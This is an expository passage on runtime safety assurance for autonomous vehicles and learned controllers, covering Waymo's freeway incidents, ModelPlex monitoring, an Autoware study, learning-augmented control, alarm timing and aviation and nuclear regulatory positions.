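Waymo compares its cars with human drivers rather than with a specification. It uses police records from the same cities and adjusts for the areas where its cars drive most. It also corrects for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74% instead of 82%, so missing data matters even in a record this large. The human figures exclude freeways.

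The recurring fault occurred on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars entered highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The company had already paused freeway rides, and it gradually resumed them from late July after making changes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

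On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and another that had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

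Incidents without injuries leave the injury statistics unchanged. Even if all eleven autumn incidents had injured someone, adding them to the June record would have raised injury crashes only from about 182 to 193, and the reduction would still have been 81%. If all eleven had caused serious injuries, the reduction in serious crashes would have fallen from 95% to 76%, still far better than human drivers' record. Yet every one of the eleven would have violated a rule against entering closed lanes.

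Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. The entries also continued after Waymo's earlier corrections, which shows how hard it is to know whether a repair has worked. For now, Waymo has responded by keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

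## Combining proofs, monitoring and a fallback controller

Engineers can build a response like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways into the control software. They prove that the vehicle is safe as long as certain assumptions hold, monitor those assumptions while it drives, and switch to a simpler controller when one fails.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A safety proof for a control loop usually establishes a statement of the form

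$$A\rightarrow[(\text{ctrl};\,\text{plant})^*]\,S$$

This means that if the assumptions $A$ hold at the start, the specification $S$ holds after every possible run of the loop. Both "ctrl" and "plant" are mathematical models, so the statement applies to a real vehicle only if its software and its motion fit them. Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, considers what a monitor can do about each part. Applied to the vehicle, the answers are:

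| Part of the statement | For the vehicle | What a monitor can do | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | It starts with room to stop | Measure it | Switch the system off |
| ctrl | Each commanded acceleration is admissible | Check every command | Replace the command |
| plant | It moves as the equation of motion predicts | Compare each step with the measurements | Use the best available fallback |
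| $S$ | $d>0$ | Nothing useful, because it has already crashed | None |

The check on commands is the action check described earlier. Checking the plant is harder because physics has no source code to inspect. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method, published in 2016, derives both checks from the model used in the proof. After each step, the monitor tests whether the model could have produced the change that the sensors recorded. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) writes this condition as

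$$\langle\alpha\rangle\,(x=x^+)$$

where $\alpha$ is one pass through the loop and $x^+$ is the newly measured state. The condition holds if at least one run of $\alpha$ leads from the old state to the new one. ModelPlex then uses a series of proof steps to turn the condition into ordinary arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly.

The vehicle is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose the proof assumes that the real acceleration $\hat a$ is always within 0.2 m/s² of the command $a$. The model allows a step if some such $\hat a$ satisfies $v^+=v+\hat a\Delta$ and $d^+=d-v\Delta-\tfrac12\hat a\Delta^2$. Solving the first equation for $\hat a$ and substituting it into the second leaves two tests on measured quantities:

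$$\left|\frac{v^+-v}{\Delta}-a\right|\le 0.2,\qquad d^+=d-\frac{v+v^+}{2}\,\Delta$$

If worn brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4, the speed falls from 10 to 9.7 m/s in one step. The first test gives a discrepancy of 1 m/s², so the monitor detects the fault immediately. However, the tolerance means that the proof can assume only 3.8 m/s² of braking, so the safe set shrinks to $d\ge v^2/7.6$.

ModelPlex's central theorem guarantees that a system whose steps all pass the resulting test keeps the safety property proved for the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex's monitors with those of the Simplex architecture. Both trigger a fallback in the same way, but ModelPlex's monitors come with a proof of their own correctness and check the whole model as well as the control decisions.

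Sensor noise makes the plant check much less sensitive. If each speed reading can be off by 0.05 m/s, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.1 m/s, which looks like an error of 1 m/s² in the acceleration. A tolerance wide enough to allow for this would also let the worn brakes pass on many steps. The 2018 extension of ModelPlex handles uncertain measurements correctly, but it cannot recover information that the sensors did not provide. Averaging over many steps can recover that information if the noise is random.

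A single step also can't refute a probabilistic model, because an outcome with 1% probability will sometimes occur. A proof based on such a model, like the supermartingale certificate, needs a betting monitor that accumulates evidence over many steps.

### The Autoware study

In October 2026, Ishii applied the ModelPlex approach by hand to the part of Autoware that follows a planned path. This part is a conventional controller that steers along an arc towards a point further down the path and uses PID control for speed.

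The full equations contain trigonometric functions that make proofs difficult, so Ishii adapted a simpler model of a ground robot. In this model, a waypoint (a target position with a target speed) moves towards the vehicle along an arc. At each step the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration that satisfy two conditions:

- *Feas* requires the waypoint to lie within a distance of about $\varepsilon$ from the arc, and the target speed range to be wide enough for one control step.
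- *Go* requires the acceleration to stay within fixed limits and to leave enough distance for reaching the target speed.

A third condition, *Init*, sets similar requirements for the starting state.

Ishii proved two properties of this model with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and continuous motion. The safety property is that the vehicle always stays within the band around the arc, and that its speed is in the target range whenever it is within $\varepsilon$ of the waypoint. The liveness property is that, as long as the vehicle is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of control actions will bring it to the waypoint at the right speed. Neither property covers obstacles, and Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work.

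Ishii compared the model with the real software by running 163 driving tasks on a map of Tokyo's Shinjuku district in each of two simulators, a simple one and AWSIM, which has a physics engine. A script cut the logs into windows, each starting from one recorded position and ending when the vehicle reached or passed its first waypoint. For each window, the script checked whether the three conditions held and whether the vehicle arrived within $\varepsilon$ of the waypoint and within a speed tolerance. The table shows the results for a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s.

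| Simulator and $\varepsilon$ | *Init* failed | Conditions held, arrived | Conditions held, did not arrive | Condition broken later, arrived | Condition broken later, did not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 0.2 m | 9.4% | 83.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| AWSIM, 0.2 m | 11.2% | 77.3% | 0% | 1.2% | 10.3% |
| Simple, 0.05 m | 9.5% | 63.9% | 0% | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| AWSIM, 0.05 m | 12.7% | 43.7% | 0% | 3.8% | 39.8% |

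At every tolerance Ishii tried, the vehicle arrived whenever the conditions held. The liveness proof does not guarantee this, because it shows only that some sequence of actions leads to the waypoint, and Autoware might have chosen a different one. The evidence is therefore experimental and comes from more than 2,200 windows in the simple simulator and about 1,500 in AWSIM at $\varepsilon=0.2$ m. Many windows overlap, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent windows would provide.

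The proof does not cover the windows where a condition failed, which made up about 16% of windows in the simple simulator and 23% in AWSIM, even with the better tolerance. These percentages leave out 7 tasks in one simulator and 19 in the other that produced no logs because planning or control had failed. A system that switched to a fallback each time a condition failed would often interrupt the drive. Ishii checked the logs afterwards and has not yet used the monitor to enforce anything, although it is fast enough to run during driving.

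The study still produced useful information about Autoware. The controller is supposed to limit acceleration to 1 m/s² in either direction, but the logs contained values up to 2.5 m/s². Ishii set the model's limit at 1.5 m/s² to cover most of these values, and the rest violated *Go*. The model fitted best with tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s. Engineers could start from these figures when setting the margins in a proof about obstacles.

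The method does not require a conventional controller. Ishii cites a 2025 study by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer that used ModelPlex to build a safeguard for a neural network driving a car.

Software systems also rely on assumptions that need monitoring. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) considers telephone networks where several AI programs control shared equipment. One program may approve a change that needs computing capacity, and another may later reduce that capacity to save energy. Both decisions were acceptable at the time, but the reduction invalidates an assumption behind the approval. Belter and Głąbowski propose storing each decision with its assumptions and checking them again when the network changes. Their design is preliminary, and they have not yet tested it.

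### Moving authority to the reference

The simplest response to a poor score is to switch controllers. When the monitor raises an alarm, the reference controller takes over from the foundation model. Engineers can also reduce the model's influence gradually. A branch of computer science called learning-augmented algorithms studies what such schemes can guarantee.

Zhao and colleagues define two main criteria, consistency and robustness. Let OPT be the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge of the future. An algorithm is $c$-consistent if its expected cost is at most $c\times\text{OPT}$ whenever the predictions are exactly right. It is $r$-robust if its expected cost is at most $r\times\text{OPT}$ whatever the predictions are.

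The two criteria pull against each other. The skier in the earlier example, who expects a long season, can buy skis after a fraction $\theta$ of the days that would make renting as expensive as buying. This gives

$$c=1+\theta,\qquad r=1+\frac1\theta$$

Setting $\theta=0.1$ trusts the forecast more than buying halfway does, which improves consistency from 1.5 to 1.1 but worsens robustness from 3 to 11. When skis cost much more than a day's rent, no deterministic rule can do noticeably better on both.

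Choosing at random between the model and the reference does not solve the problem. If a vehicle follows the model on 90% of journeys and the model's worst-case loss is unbounded, the expected loss is unbounded too.

Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, applies these ideas to physical systems. The controller uses model predictive control, which means that at every step it plans $k$ steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The plan depends on unknown quantities, such as wind or road grip. A machine-learning model supplies predictions $\phi$ of these quantities, and engineers supply cautious nominal values $\kappa$. The planner uses the blend

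$$\lambda\,\phi+(1-\lambda)\,\kappa$$

where the confidence parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the model predicts that the brakes will deliver 3.2 m/s², and the nominal value is 4. With $\lambda=0.75$ the planner assumes 3.4.

The controller adjusts $\lambda$ while it runs. Once the true values are available, it computes the size of the blend's error and moves $\lambda$ in the direction that would have reduced it. Because each plan covers $k$ steps, this feedback is $k$ steps old. If the brakes deliver 3.2 m/s² and $k=1$, the gap to full confidence shrinks by about 6% at each step with the learning rate from Li's experiments, so it halves roughly every ten steps.

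Li measures success by the competitive ratio, which is the largest possible value of the controller's cost divided by $J^\star$, the cost of the best controller that knew the future. The main theorem is

$$\text{competitive ratio}\ \le\ 1+2\sqrt\zeta+\zeta$$

$$\zeta=\frac{K}{J^\star}\left(\gamma^2\rho(k)^2\,T+\frac{E\bar E}{E+\bar E}+4C^2\gamma^2\sqrt{Tk+k^2}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $K$ and $C$ are constants of the system. The first term in the bracket is the penalty for looking only $k$ steps ahead, where $\gamma$ is the width of the range of allowed values and $\rho(k)$ measures how much events $k$ steps away affect the current action. In the middle term, $E$ is the total squared error of the model's predictions and $\bar E$ is the total squared error of the nominal values. The last term is the penalty for having to learn $\lambda$.

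The middle term gives the controller both properties because it is zero when the model is perfect and never exceeds $\bar E$, however wrong the model is. The printed formula underestimates the remaining error when the two sources make the same mistakes. If their errors are identical, blending changes nothing and the remaining error is $E$, but the formula gives $E/2$. The true value is never more than twice the printed one, so the correction changes the constant but not the general conclusion.

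For linear systems with quadratic costs, Li also gives a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to constant factors, if there are enough disturbances and the controls can influence every part of the state. Li states this bound for any policy but proves it only for controllers that blend predictions with a fixed $\lambda$.

In one simulation, a robot followed a curved path for 200 steps, and an attacker corrupted the predictions on two of every five steps during the middle third. Li's controller reduced $\lambda$ almost to zero during the attack and had the lowest total cost of the four controllers tested. Ordinary model predictive control, which relied entirely on the predictions, became unstable.

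The theorem limits cost but does not prevent violations of the specification. Safety comes from one of its assumptions, that any action safe for one allowed value of the unknown quantities is safe for all of them. The vehicle fails this requirement near the edge of its safe set, where a command of −3.5 m/s² can be enough with good brakes but not with worn ones. The blending therefore has to start from only those actions that are safe in every allowed case, which an action check can select. The other assumptions are that the system can be stabilised, that costs and dynamics are smooth, that a small change in the predictions causes only a small change in the plan, and that the controller later learns the true values exactly.

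The method also needs predictions of physical quantities. Most vision-language-action models output actions instead, and Li leaves that case to future work.

Guarantees for language models are weaker still. Zhao and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, found no result that unconditionally verifies the premise such a guarantee requires for a particular language model. In one study they cite, the theorems assume a predictor that reliably identifies the most frequent items in a data stream. The researchers tested ChatGPT and Gemini as this predictor, but good results on the test streams do not prove that either model meets the assumption on every stream.

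A robustness theorem that covers every possible prediction avoids this difficulty, because engineers don't need to establish anything about the language model. Consistency helps performance, but a safety case should depend only on robustness and on checks that hold for any output.

A system can have a poor ratio even when each of its components has a good one. Suppose a route planner chooses a road on which even perfect driving takes twice as long as on the best road. If the driving controller has a ratio of 1.1, the overall ratio can reach 2.2. Zhao and colleagues derive conditions for such calculations, which require knowing how much each component can worsen the problem it passes on.

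### Whether an alarm can come in time

At 8 m/s the example vehicle needs two seconds and 8 m to stop. The monitors in earlier sections took the following times to detect a fault, assuming ten steps a second.

| Method | Steps | Time | Distance at 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action check | Before the action | None | 0 m |
| Betting on weak brakes, wet road | 36 | 3.6 s | 29 m |
| Betting with coordinates, windy line | 350 | 35 s | 280 m |
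| Differential monitor, wet road | 4,550 | 7.6 min | 3.6 km |

Suppose a fault begins at the moment the vehicle detects an obstacle $D$ metres away, and the vehicle keeps its speed until the alarm. An alarm after $k$ steps comes in time only if the distance travelled plus the stopping distance is less than $D$:

$$k\,v\Delta+\frac{v^2}{8}<D\qquad\text{or}\qquad k<\frac{D-v^2/8}{v\Delta}$$

If the vehicle is moving at 8 m/s and an obstacle is 50 m away, the alarm must come within 52 steps. A delay of 36 steps is short enough, but 350 steps is too long. At 20 m/s the vehicle needs the whole 50 m to stop, so no delay is acceptable.

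Even the 36-step monitor may be too slow if it collects data only while the vehicle brakes. A full stop from 8 m/s lasts 20 steps, too few to trigger an alarm. It therefore has to detect weak brakes from earlier stops, when the vehicle had more than enough room to stop.

Action checks therefore have to prevent harm that could occur within a few steps. Aggregate monitors can detect slow changes and show when a model is no longer reliable, which leaves fewer unsafe proposals for the action check to catch. Suppose a software update makes the model propose an unsafe action on 1% of steps, and the check misses one unsafe proposal in a thousand, independently each time. If the alarm comes after 350 steps, the model makes three or four unsafe proposals before it, and the chance that one gets through is about 0.35%. Without an alarm, the model makes about 360 unsafe proposals in an hour, and the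 chance rises to about 30%.

The monitor can also warn engineers before the check's assumptions fail, if they leave a margin. They might design the check for braking of 3.5 m/s², although new brakes deliver 4, and set the monitor to raise an alarm when the average falls below 3.8. This leaves plenty of time to respond when brakes wear out over months, but not when the vehicle reaches a patch of ice. To handle ice, the vehicle needs either a test that works in a single step, like the plant check in ModelPlex, or a braking assumption that already allows for ice.

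Without such a margin, the fallback may fail because it relies on the same weak brakes that caused the alarm. After an alarm about the brakes, the system should lower the speed limit and increase the required distance well before the next obstacle.

### The cost of switching and actions that cannot be undone

A handover can delay or disrupt a system. Zhao and colleagues give the example of two programs that manage a computer's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. The two programs would keep different items, so switching means reloading many of them, and a valid guarantee has to include those reloads. A PID controller has a similar problem because its output depends on accumulated past errors. If it has not been running, engineers have to give it a sensible starting value, or the vehicle may jerk when it takes over.

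False alarms also make the vehicle use the fallback unnecessarily. If a monitor averages one false alarm per hour of normal operation and each one puts the fallback in charge for five minutes, these alarms keep the vehicle under the fallback about 8% of the time. Frequent switching back and forth would be worse, so the rule for returning control to the model should require more evidence than a brief improvement in the model's score.

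That evidence is hard to collect while the model is not in control. Engineers can run the model in the background and score its predictions of what the reference controller's actions will do, but the effects of its own proposals remain unknown. Zhao and colleagues note that such background tests need extra assumptions when the outcomes depend on which controller is active.

Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email or deleting a database that has no backup. A software agent therefore needs a check before each such action, however good its average record is. An aggregate monitor is more suitable for actions that someone can undo after an alarm.

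Stopping is not always safe. If an alarm stops an agent after it has cancelled a customer's old booking but before it has made the new one, the customer has no booking. A car that stops on a freeway may be hit from behind. The fallback controller therefore needs its own safety argument for every point at which it might take over.

### What regulators ask for

None of the regulatory positions described here allows a good average record to replace an independent check. However, most of the documents are drafts, proposals or roadmaps, and they do not require a proof for every step.

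The most detailed is a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, which two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The earlier target was June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the seventh draft to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting.

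That draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment. It also excludes functions above level C on aviation's scale of development assurance, where level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The draft would not cover many foundation-model controllers, because developers often refine them with reinforcement learning. The committee plans to cover that technique in a second edition, and EUROCAE lists an analysis of the gaps for June 2027.

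The same presentation comes closest to accepting performance as evidence of safety. It describes a "performance-based approach" and says that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Developers must still assess the hazards of the whole system, and they cannot use the draft standard for the most dangerous functions. The draft therefore relies on measured performance only where a failure would have limited consequences, and combines it with system-level safeguards.

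The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. It published the draft, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the draft as the first step in making the rules and says the public has three months to comment.

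An earlier concept paper from EASA has a separate chapter on reducing the risks that remain after developers have trained and tested a model. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* lists this risk reduction as one of the four parts of EASA's framework, alongside trustworthiness analysis, assurance of the learning process and explainability. The separation suggests that EASA would expect developers to deal with the remaining risk even when test results are good.

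Grosvenor and colleagues cite a 2024 roadmap for the FAA's position. They interpret the American and European guidance as putting learned components behind an independently designed monitor, with hard limits and human supervision. Their company sells a system built this way, so they have an interest in that reading. The SAE and EUROCAE presentation is less explicit about a separate monitor. They also note that air traffic controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft under an AI-assisted system that the FAA introduced in September 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report published in June, says it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

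The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an assessment of gaps in its rules for AI in 2024. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, it expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, and it lists rare inputs, changed conditions and the lack of a reliable way to judge whether outputs are correct among the problems with learned models. The assessment is not a rule. The commission anticipates autonomous operation in Part 57, its 2026 rule for very small reactors, but that rule is still a proposal.
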